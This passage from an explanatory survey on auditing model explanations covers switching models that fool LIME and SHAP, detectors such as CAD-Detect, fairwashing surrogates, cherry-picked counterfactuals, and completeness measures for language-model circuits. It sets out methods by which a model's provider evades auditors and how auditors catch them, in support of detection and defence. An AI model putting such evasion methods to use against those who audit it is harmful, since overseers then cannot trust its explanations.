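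Changing only gender on a real record exposes both models, as it did the altered loan model. The record (1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1), which is also realistic, and the output drops from 1 to 0. The test is less reliable when other entries reveal gender, such as an entry for maternity leave. Changing gender alone may then produce an unrealistic record, and a switching model would apply its harmless rule to it. The auditor would have to change those entries too, or compare real men and women who are otherwise similar.

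### Detecting the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer assume an auditor who can submit records and see the decisions, but doesn't know what type of model makes them. The auditor first collects a reference sample of realistic records and gets the model's decision on each. These records should not come from the data the provider used to build the model.

The auditor then checks whether the model's output on any other record fits its outputs on similar reference records. The method finds the nearest reference records and separates those with the same output from those with a different one. With d_same and d_other for the distances to these two groups, the score is

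score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

A low score means the output is surprising, because the model gave similar people a different decision. If none of the neighbours has the same output, the score is 0. Carmichael and Scheirer used the 15 nearest records and took the largest distance in each group.

In the example, let the reference sample be the four realistic records and the distance be the number of entries that differ. For the query (0, 1, 0), the switching model returns 1. The two reference records with an output of 0 each differ from the query in 1 entry, and the two with an output of 1 each differ in 2, so the score is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The gender model returns 0 for the same query, so its score is 2/3.

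The detector, CAD-Detect, compares many scores because a single low score is weak evidence. It sets aside a tenth of the reference records, has the explainer generate queries around them, and scores both the records and the queries against the other nine tenths. It then compares the areas under the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this amounts to subtracting the queries' average score from the real records' average score. If the difference is above a threshold, the detector reports manipulation.

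The table gives this difference for models that discriminated openly and for switching models. Where there are two numbers, the first is for one harmless feature and the second is for two harmless features.

| | LIME, open | LIME, switching | SHAP, open | SHAP, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | -0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |
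| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | -0.05 | 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that CAD-Detect caught every switching model without a false alarm. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range so narrow that they could hardly have chosen a threshold within it without knowing the results. The numbers also varied between runs by about 0.01, the width of that range.

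SHAP is easier than LIME to defend against such manipulation because its queries are more realistic. An unmanipulated model's outputs on SHAP's queries are consistent with the reference sample, but LIME's queries are so far from real data that even an unmanipulated model's outputs on them look unusual.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, because the tests used only three open models for each explainer, and each was a single-feature rule, which behaves predictably on any input. A neural network trained in good faith can behave erratically on unrealistic records, and these tests don't show how often CAD-Detect would wrongly flag such a network as manipulated.

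### Removing the suspect queries

CAD-Defend can use the same scores to repair an explanation. The explainer generates its queries as usual, and CAD-Defend scores the model's output on each. It discards the queries that score below a threshold and generates new ones until enough remain. The explainer then computes the explanation from these.

Carmichael and Scheirer measured the repair by comparing each explanation's ranking of the features with the features the model used on real records. Higher numbers in the table mean better agreement. The measure stays far below 1 even for open models, so only comparisons within a row are informative. The switching models here had one harmless feature.

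| | Open model | Switching model | Switching model with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

CAD-Defend mostly restored the agreement, and race or gender returned to the top of the rankings, except with LIME on Communities and Crime with one harmless feature. There, race ranked second more often but did not regain first place. CAD-Defend can also change the explanation of a model with no hidden behavior. For the open model on Communities and Crime, it lowered LIME's agreement from 0.21 to 0.16 and raised SHAP's from 0.08 to 0.20. It removes surprising outputs whatever their cause, so it may discard evidence of how the model treats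 unusual people.

An auditor needs fairly little data for this. On COMPAS, the scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the reference records, and CAD-Detect's results stabilized at about 1,000 queries. But realistic records can be expensive to collect, and the provider may charge for each query. A provider might also notice many similar queries in a row and switch to the harmless rule for all of them, so Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people. They did not test a provider who manipulates only occasionally, which they expect to be harder to detect. *Crushing the Evidence* (August 2026) reports evading this kind of detector.

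### Explainers with more realistic queries

A provider could not single out the explainer's queries if they looked like real records. One way to make them realistic is to restrict them with rules. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues present CLIME, a version of LIME that generates only queries that obey the user's rules. For a bank's marketing data, one rule was that students are unmarried and under 35. Another was that the result of the previous contact is unknown exactly when the bank has never contacted the customer. These and other rules changed which five features the explanation listed as most important.

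In the Shapley example, the rule t = i would leave only the four realistic records, on which the switching model and the gender model are identical. But this approach requires someone to know the rules, and Carmichael and Scheirer point out that CLIME also requires discrete data. Rules exclude impossible records more easily than unlikely ones. By default, CLIME samples evenly from all the records the rules allow, so a provider might still recognise its queries by how many rare combinations they contain.

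**Neighbourhood SHAP**, described in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021), needs no rules. It keeps SHAP's substitutions but gives more weight to values from people who resemble the applicant. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance to another person's values and σ, the bandwidth, sets the size of the neighbourhood. For an applicant with an income of 2, the substituted tax payments would come mostly from people with similar incomes, so the resulting records would stay close to the data manifold.

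Models trained to recognise SHAP's queries did worse when the neighbourhoods were smaller. Neighbourhood SHAP and ordinary SHAP were also used to explain the decisions of a switching model, built for COMPAS, about ten randomly chosen people. The harmless feature had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP explanations, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than with ordinary SHAP.

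The drawback is that the attributions explain a different quantity, the output minus the average output in the neighbourhood rather than in the whole population. In data on bicycle rentals, ordinary SHAP gave a warm day's temperature a positive attribution, because warm days have more rentals than average. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative attribution, because among similarly warm days, slightly higher temperatures went with fewer rentals.

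Neighbourhood SHAP can hide the effect of gender even when nobody has manipulated anything. In the original loan model, ordinary SHAP gave the refused woman -0.9 for gender and +0.1 for income. Suppose incomes in the same population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both men and women. With a bandwidth of 1, Neighbourhood SHAP gives her about -0.03 and +0.03. Men and women are 2 apart on the gender scale, so a man's gender value gets only exp(−4), or about 2%, of the weight of a woman's. The method therefore compares her almost entirely with other women, whom the bank treats just as badly.

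The COMPAS test could not reveal this problem, because the model used only race on real records and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compared shares of the total. An auditor can avoid the problem by leaving gender out of the distance. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also recommend plotting the attributions for a range of bandwidths, which requires no further model queries. They acknowledge that small neighbourhoods give less stable results where data are sparse, and that ordinary distances can mislead when there are many features.

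Another version, conditional SHAP, chooses the missing entries to fit the ones already filled in. If the applicant's income is 1, for example, tax must also be 1. Conditional SHAP gives two models the same explanation whenever they agree on all real records, so switching achieves nothing. But *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that this method credits features for being correlated with each other, even if the model doesn't use them.

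In the three-entry example, suppose half of the applicants are men, 80% of men have the high income and 80% of women have the low one. The attributions for the applicant (1, 1, 1) are then

| Model | g | i | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns gender | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switching model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Returns income | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The third model never uses gender, but gender gets a credit of 0.1 because knowing that the applicant is a man raises his expected income. An auditor who treats any credit for gender as proof of discrimination would wrongly accuse the bank. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps SHAP's ordinary substitutions but evaluates the model only on the data manifold.

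**EMaP**, by contrast, deliberately moves records off the manifold, but only by small steps at right angles to it. Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) argue that such steps preserve the shape of the data better than steps along the manifold. If two records are 1 apart and each moves 0.1 directly away from the other along the manifold, the distance between them grows to 1.2. If they instead move 0.1 in opposite directions at right angles to the manifold, the distance grows to √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02. Vu and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this for small steps and data in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are features. On curved data, EMaP has to estimate a flat approximation around each point. Unlike some other defences, it doesn't need a second model to generate realistic records, so a provider has one less component to attack.

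EMaP makes an explainer's queries harder to recognise, but a provider can sometimes manipulate an explanation without recognising them. The loan model that Anders and colleagues altered applies the same formula to every record, and its huge weights for income and tax take effect as soon as a query leaves the data manifold. A linear explanation fitted to EMaP's queries would reproduce those weights, so gender would again look unimportant.

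## Explanations selected or invented by the provider

A bank can mislead an auditor without altering its model. It can summarise the model in a way that leaves out the discrimination, invent a reason for each refusal, or report the least damaging of several true explanations. Checking the model for tampering won't detect any of these, because the model is genuine.

### Fair-looking surrogates

A surrogate rarely agrees with the model about every applicant, and the bank can choose where the two disagree. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the model accepts 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, and the difference between them, 0.2, is a common measure of unfairness. A surrogate that accepts the same people plus another 100 women has an unfairness of 0. It disagrees with the model about only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%.

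With enough freedom, a surrogate can reduce the unfairness by g while disagreeing with the model about at most g/2 of the applicants, because it only has to change decisions in the smaller group. Such a surrogate can therefore hide a difference of 10 percentage points with a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity is even less informative when most people get the same answer. If the bank refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone treats men and women equally and still has a fidelity of 90%.

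The bank can't openly add 100 women to the list, however. It needs a short, innocent-looking set of rules that happens to have this effect. *Fairwashing* searched for such rules with an algorithm called LaundryML, which goes through many lists of if-then rules and gives each one a penalty:

(1 − β) × share of disagreements with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The algorithm collects 50 lists for each setting, and the bank can pick the one it likes best. The table shows the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. One used US census records (the Adult Income dataset) to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other used the COMPAS records to predict reoffending. The last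 two columns show where gender (Adult Income) or race (COMPAS) ranked among the features that influenced the answers.

| | Unfairness, model | Unfairness, surrogate | Fidelity | Rank, model | Rank, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 91% | 2nd | last |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 75% | 5th | 13th |

The COMPAS surrogate disagrees with the model about one defendant in four, and an auditor could reject it for that reason alone. The Adult Income surrogate is harder to reject. It disagrees with the model about 9% of people, but reducing the unfairness by 0.072 requires disagreement about at most 3.6%. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the rule list being short, and an honest list of the same length would have much of it too.

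*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* repeated the test with four types of model, four measures of unfairness and two more datasets. The surrogates were now logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a yes-or-no answer. Surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on records of Taiwanese credit card users. The credit card result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those models already had an unfairness of at most 0.04.

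### New people and new models

A bank may fit its surrogate to the people who have complained. An auditor could check for manipulation by testing the surrogate on other people, but most manipulated surrogates would pass. In the early results of *Fairwashing*, fidelity tended to be slightly lower outside the group of complainants. In the larger experiments of *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, the surrogates achieved similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on people who weren't used to fit them, and fidelity dropped considerably in only a fraction of cases.

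Replacing the model doesn't reliably expose the surrogate either. On Adult Income, one surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built to explain for 95% of people, and with three other types of model for 94%, 95% and 93%. This isn't very surprising, because models that learn the same task from the same data tend to give most people the same answer. Surrogates did not transfer for some combinations of model and fairness measure, but a bank that updates its model could often keep using its old, misleading summary.

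An auditor can instead measure how much freedom the bank had to choose a misleading surrogate. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* does this by finding the lowest unfairness among all surrogates of a given type with at least a given fidelity. If the fairest of them is almost as unfair as the model, the bank can't fairwash with that type of surrogate. The range of possible unfairness was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which is consistent with the higher fidelity of the fairwashed surrogates on Adult Income. A wide range shows only that the bank could have fairwashed.

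### Comparing fidelity between groups

How the surrogate's errors are distributed across groups is better evidence. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the surrogate matches the model's decision for every man but for only 80% of the women. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a detector that calculates the surrogate's fidelity separately for each group and measures the gap between the results. The paper reports that the gap was significantly larger for fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones, and that the detector still worked against a provider who knew about it and tried to evade it.

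An honest surrogate can also fail this test. A few rules can't capture every case, so it may describe a small or varied group less well. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that an imperfect surrogate will always diverge somewhat, and that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing in general. An auditor therefore has to decide how much divergence is suspicious, and needs honest surrogates for comparison.

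It also matters how the auditor compares the groups. Here are two surrogates that both accept men and women at equal rates:

| | Only women's decisions changed | Both groups' decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Men the model accepts and the surrogate refuses | 0 | 50 |
| Women the model refuses and the surrogate accepts | 100 | 50 |
| Fidelity for men | 100% | 90% |
| Fidelity for women | 80% | 90% |

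An auditor who compares only the fidelity percentages would miss the surrogate that changes both groups' decisions. But all its errors about men are refusals and all its errors about women are acceptances, so counting the two kinds of error separately will reveal the pattern.

The auditor needs the model's decisions and the applicants' gender to calculate fidelity by group. The auditor can use the same data to compute the model's acceptance rates directly, which are 60% and 40% whatever the surrogate shows. Comparing fidelity between the groups adds evidence that the explanation is misleading. The bank could also supply false decisions. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) proposes checking the provider's answers against a second source of data.

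### Invented reasons

A bank can make a new surrogate for each person who complains, and that surrogate only has to match the model's decision for that person. *Fairwashing* tried this for 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had rejected and 285 black defendants from the COMPAS records. For each person, LaundryML fitted its rules to the most similar tenth of the group. With β set to 0.9, it found a rule list for each of them that gave the model's answer in their case. The women's rule lists had an unfairness of exactly 0 among the people similar to each woman.

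Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, argue that someone who receives only one explanation from a remote service can't tell whether it is true. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason. They mention Facebook's explanations of why users see particular advertisements, which other researchers had found incomplete and sometimes misleading.

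The argument allows the customer to demand that the explanation be a rule that applies to her and leads to the decision she received. For example, the bank refused the woman with an income of 2 because of her gender, but it tells her, "We refuse everyone with an income below 3." Her income is below 3 and the bank did refuse her, so the explanation passes every check she can make. She would have to know how the bank treats other people to find out that the rule is false.

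Such rules are easy to find, because half of all possible rules that ignore gender would refuse her. Each of these rules can be paired with its opposite, which accepts everyone the original refuses and refuses everyone it accepts, so exactly one rule in each pair refuses her. The bank can choose the most plausible of the rules that do.

### Catching the lie with a second explanation

Suppose a man with an income of 2 also applies. The bank accepts him and tells him, "We accept everyone with an income above 1." This explanation also passes every check he can make on his own. But if he compares it with the woman's explanation, he will see that her rule excludes an income of 2, so at least one of the two explanations is false.

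Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they have the same values for all permitted features but receive different decisions. A model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one incoherent pair, because otherwise changing the forbidden features would never change a decision. A model that ignores the forbidden features has none, because its decisions depend only on the permitted ones. Testing every possible applicant would therefore show whether a model uses a forbidden feature, but there are far too many applicants to test.

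An auditor can find an incoherent pair from the decisions alone, but explanations can make the search easier because a stated rule applies to more people than the one who received it. If the bank says it refuses everyone with an income below 3, an accepted man with an income of 2.5 contradicts that rule, even though he isn't an exact match for the woman. A bank that invents reasons is therefore less likely to be caught if they are vague, so an auditor should insist on rules specific enough for a decision to contradict.

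Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit records to see how rare incoherent pairs are in practice. They treated employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features. They took 50 people, gave each the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the network's decision changed. If a share p of such pairs is incoherent, the probability of finding none in n random attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last two columns show how large n must be for this probability to fall below 1% and 0.1%.

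| Features replaced | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed, 99% confidence | Pairs needed, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan say 99% confidence requires the numbers of pairs in the last column, but they swap the figures for employment and age. Based on their percentages, those numbers are actually enough for 99.9% confidence, so catching the lie with 99% confidence takes about a third fewer pairs than they report. In another test, they gave applicants random values for one forbidden feature at a time, and 8.09% of the pairs were incoherent. But random values make the applicants less realistic, so a provider might recognise them as tests.

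They conclude that detection is impractical for an isolated user, which seems right for someone who applies for a loan once. Detection is much more practical for an auditor who can submit records automatically, unless the bank limits the number of queries. The percentages were also low partly because nobody had trained these networks to discriminate, and sex and status seldom affected their decisions.

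Stronger discrimination takes fewer pairs to detect. Suppose the bank would also accept every woman it accepts if she were a man. The share of incoherent pairs is then the difference between the men's and women's acceptance rates. If the bank accepts 50% of men and 40% of women, one pair in ten is incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. The women's rate is then 80% of the men's, the threshold in a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

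Finding one incoherent pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, but finding none doesn't rule it out. A model could mistreat only a few unusual applicants, and random tests would almost never detect it. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore suggest that users pool their observations, or that researchers develop cryptographic proofs for explanations, similar to the proofs that exist for other remote computations.

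### Selected counterfactuals

The bank can also mislead a customer without lying, because many different changes can reverse the same decision. Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual methods on one person from an Australian credit dataset whom the model had refused, and nine found an explanation. One explanation changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while another changed all 14 features, including sex. A provider could include any feature it liked in the explanation by switching between methods.

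Hinns and colleagues give an example in which Bob refuses Alice a loan. Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. He tells Alice that he would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. But Bob had also found that he would have accepted her if she had been a man. That explanation changes one feature instead of two, so by his stated preference he should have reported it.

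Their definition of cherry-picking starts with every explanation that the provider's models and methods can produce for the applicant. If a method uses randomness, each random seed (the number that determines the random choices) counts as a separate method. A criterion, such as the number of changed features, ranks the explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's true criterion.

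The definition requires someone to fix a sound criterion before looking at the explanations. Otherwise, Bob could say that his true criterion was to avoid mentioning gender, and his explanation to Alice would rank first. Hinns and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, but it is hard to enforce, because a provider can look at the explanations first and then choose a respectable criterion. Their example is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. These are two of the five explanations available for her:

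| Changes | Number of changed features | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Of the five explanations, the one that mentions gender is the best by number of changes, while the one without gender is the best by distance when every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both criteria are common, and an auditor who sees only the one the provider chose would have no reason to object.

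### Three levels of access

Hinns and colleagues ask what an auditor can detect with full, partial or no access to the procedure behind the explanations. With full access, the auditor gets the models, the methods, the criterion, the code and all the seeds that the provider says it used. The auditor can then rerun the procedure and check whether each reported explanation ranks first.

In one test, the provider ran a method called DiCE random with ten seeds on a model of the Adult Income data, then chose which of the ten explanations to report. The method changes one feature at a time to a value from another person's record, then tries two features, then more, and stops as soon as the decision changes. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest of the ten explanations, the auditor could see that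 this was often false.

When the provider claimed instead to report the explanation with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Many explanations change the same number of features, so the provider could usually find one that avoided the sensitive features and changed just as few. If the selection is detectable in 8% of cases, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of missing it. The auditor would need to check 56 cases to reduce that chance below 1%.

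An auditor with full access still sees only what the provider discloses. If the provider tried 1,000 random seeds and disclosed only the ten whose results it preferred, the auditor would reproduce those results exactly and find nothing wrong.

An auditor with partial access lacks some of this information, such as the seeds or the model itself. The auditor might look for unusually poor explanations, since excluding some options should make them worse on average. To test this, Hinns and colleagues compared an unrestricted search with one that could not change sensitive features. They ran both searches with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, and calculated the average number of changed features for the same 500 people each time. The restricted search did better, changing fewer features on average, in 25 of the 100 comparisons.

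This can happen because DiCE random stops at the first change that works, and removing some features can make it try fewer useless changes and more good ones. The restricted search was still worse in most comparisons, but an auditor with only one set of explanations can't tell whether a poor average comes from selection or an unlucky seed. Switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed, which gives the provider even more options to choose from.

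An auditor without access to the procedure has only the explanations, which several customers or a journalist may have collected. Hinns and colleagues consider detecting manipulation infeasible in almost all realistic cases of this kind, and support this view with two propositions.

### When explanations alone can expose the provider

The first proposition is that cherry-picking is undetectable if there are no restrictions on the model, the method or the criterion. Every explanation is then the output of some possible model and method, so no explanation can contradict the provider's account. To show that the provider did not cherry-pick, the auditor would have to rule out every explanation that might rank higher. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so there are finitely many explanations in practice, but usually far too many to check. Showing that the provider did cherry-pick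 can be much easier, because one higher-ranking explanation is enough.

The second proposition concerns a provider who commits to a limited class of models, such as linear ones. It uses the VC dimension to measure how limited the class is. This is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If no model in the class fits all the reported explanations, the provider's account must be false.

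Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model of income and gender. It tells a woman that it would have accepted her if she had earned more, and tells a man that it would have accepted him if he had earned less. A linear model has only one weight for income, so earning more either helps everyone or hurts everyone. The two explanations can't both come from a linear model.

This contradiction shows that the bank misdescribed its model or its method, but not that it was hiding the role of gender. Looking for contradictions also wouldn't expose Bob if he really had a linear model and told Alice only true things about it. With the linear loan model described at the start, the bank could truthfully tell every refused woman that she needed an income above 9, without mentioning gender. These explanations wouldn't conflict with each other, so an auditor would notice the discrimination only by comparing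 them with the cases of men whom the bank accepted on an income of 2.

Since checking afterwards is unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. Regulators and industries would agree on standard methods and criteria, and providers would use seeds declared in advance or average their results over several seeds. Searches would stop after a set number of steps instead of a set time, because a time limit gives different results on different computers.

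### Models built to mislead the search

A provider who can also train the model can make the search find different explanations for different groups. In the Communities and Crime experiment mentioned in the previous section, a small change to the non-protected group's records made a favourable decision look much easier to reach. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how they trained a model to do this.

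The search method of Wachter and colleagues looks for a changed record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − 1)² + distance from x to x′

where f is the model's probability of a favourable decision and λ balances the two terms. It starts at the applicant's record x and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the total. This is like walking downhill in fog, which leads to the bottom of a nearby valley but not necessarily the lowest one. People who start on opposite sides of a ridge can end up far apart even if they start close together.

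Slack and colleagues trained a model together with a small shift to apply to people's records. When the search for changes that would reverse the model's decision started from the real records, it found only large changes for both groups. When it started from the shifted records of the non-protected group, it found small ones. In one loan example, the shift changed a man's age by half a year. A bank could apply the shift to men only and give them much easier advice than women. The manipulated model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one.

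The other three search methods tested were harder to manipulate. On the same data, the shift made the distances 2.3 to 4.5 times shorter, compared with 20 times for the method of Wachter and colleagues. On German Credit, where the search could change only 7 features instead of 99, the shift roughly halved the distances for most methods. The suggested changes were not noticeably unrealistic, so an auditor couldn't detect the manipulation by looking for unrealistic suggestions.

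The most effective defence was to start the search from a randomly altered copy of the record. The shift then shortened the distances by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, with little effect on accuracy. A model with a quarter of the parameters was also harder to manipulate, but its accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

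An auditor can also search more thoroughly. Slack and colleagues measured all distances from the original records, including the short ones that the search found after the shift, so the easy changes were already available to the non-protected group. A search that starts from many different points has a good chance of finding them without knowing the shift.

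## Completeness in explanations of language models

The bank might instead give its loan applications to a language model, which reads and writes text. Researchers often explain such a model by identifying the internal parts that produced an answer, or by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Neither explanation has to add up to the output, so completeness needs a different definition.

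### Circuits and their backups

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process the information at each position. A circuit is a subset of these parts that supposedly performs a particular task.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and 3.56 higher on average across all of them.

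They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. To run it alone, they replaced every other head's output with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept information about the grammar but removed information about which name appeared twice. The circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's score difference. They call this closeness to the full model's performance faithfulness.

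A faithful circuit can perform the task, but the model may have other ways of performing it. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. While the name movers were working, these backup heads mostly copied less or did something else.

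Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness by comparing the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both. If F is the average score difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit, then for every subset K of the circuit

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

Suppose a model has two identical parts, either of which is enough for the task, and the circuit contains only the first. The circuit works as well as the model. But if we remove the first part from both, the circuit fails and the model still works.

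A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly. But they also searched for the subsets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, adding one head at a time. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score difference, so the circuit was incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup heads did the task about as well but failed even the easier tests. The search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

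### The measure in use now

Researchers now usually test only one subset, the entire circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which follows earlier work by Marks and colleagues, uses the formula

completeness = (F(M without C) − F(nothing)) / (F(M) − F(nothing))

where "nothing" is the model with every part replaced by its average. A perfect score is 0, which means that the model does no better without the circuit than with no working parts at all. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls a similar procedure standard. It adds neurons to a circuit until the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and removing it destroys that behaviour. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95 or more.

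This test takes much less computation than the original one, but it can miss a backup. Suppose a model answers correctly if part D works and at least one of A and B works, and someone proposes the circuit of A and D. That circuit omits B, which can replace A.

| Parts left working | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, D (full model) | yes |
| A, D (circuit) | yes |
| B (model without the circuit) | no |
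| D (circuit without A) | no |
| B, D (model without A) | yes |

The circuit gets perfect scores for both faithfulness and completeness, although it leaves out the backup, B. The test can't detect this omission because removing D also disables B. Removing only A would reveal it.

*Query Circuits* (2025) ran models using only the parts outside the proposed circuit. Scores were uniformly low whichever method had found the circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality. A low score shows only that the remaining parts can't do the task alone.

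Two kinds of intervention, used together, can reveal backups. One corrupts a part of the model in a normal run, and the other restores a part in a corrupted run. If either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce the answer, corrupting A changes nothing, but restoring A brings back the answer. If both are necessary, corrupting A destroys the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If A and B each add something to the score, both interventions have an effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and combines the two interventions to find all three.

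Some researchers still apply the criterion of Wang and colleagues. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applied it to a model that learns from examples to add 1 to every sum. It found no sign of a backup for either of two classes of heads, since removing either class made both the circuit and the full model go back to ordinary addition.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on its task. A larger set of 189 heads produced a higher margin than the intact model, because some of the omitted heads had been reducing it. An explanation that leaves out such heads is incomplete, even though its circuit scores above 100%.

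The score also depends on what replaces the removed parts. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a part may always give the same non-zero output on a task. Setting that output to zero can ruin the model's answer, while replacing it with the part's output on another example changes nothing. An auditor can compare two completeness scores only if both tests used the same replacement.

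### Attribution graphs and their error terms

A circuit made of whole heads doesn't show what information the heads pass on. Individual neurons aren't much easier to interpret, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead trained a substitute for the MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call its units features, and only a small share of them are active at once. Many respond to something a person can name, such as a word in an acronym. (These features are internal units, unlike the input features in earlier sections.)

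The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model. The largest replacement model built for an 18-layer model used 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amount back at every layer and position. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original model's output exactly. But the corrections are specific to the prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, so the two models can differ on any other input.

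The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the answer. Each correction appears as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own. Error nodes show where this method's explanation is incomplete and how much the features failed to account for, but not why they failed.

Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of errors. Both use the absolute values of the arrows' weights, rescaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at errors.

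Suppose an answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 70% of its input from the prompt and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For the completeness score, we give the answer a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, and leave out nodes without inputs:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.76

The difference between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the number of steps. In a chain where every node gets 10% of its input from errors, the completeness score is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.9 after one step and 0.59 after five.

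For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When they used a separate substitute for each layer, with features that can't write directly to later layers, the completeness score was 0.78 and the replacement score was 0.37.

The full graphs are too large to read, so a reader sees a pruned version. Anything removed then counts as an error. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell as the graph became smaller:

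| Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|
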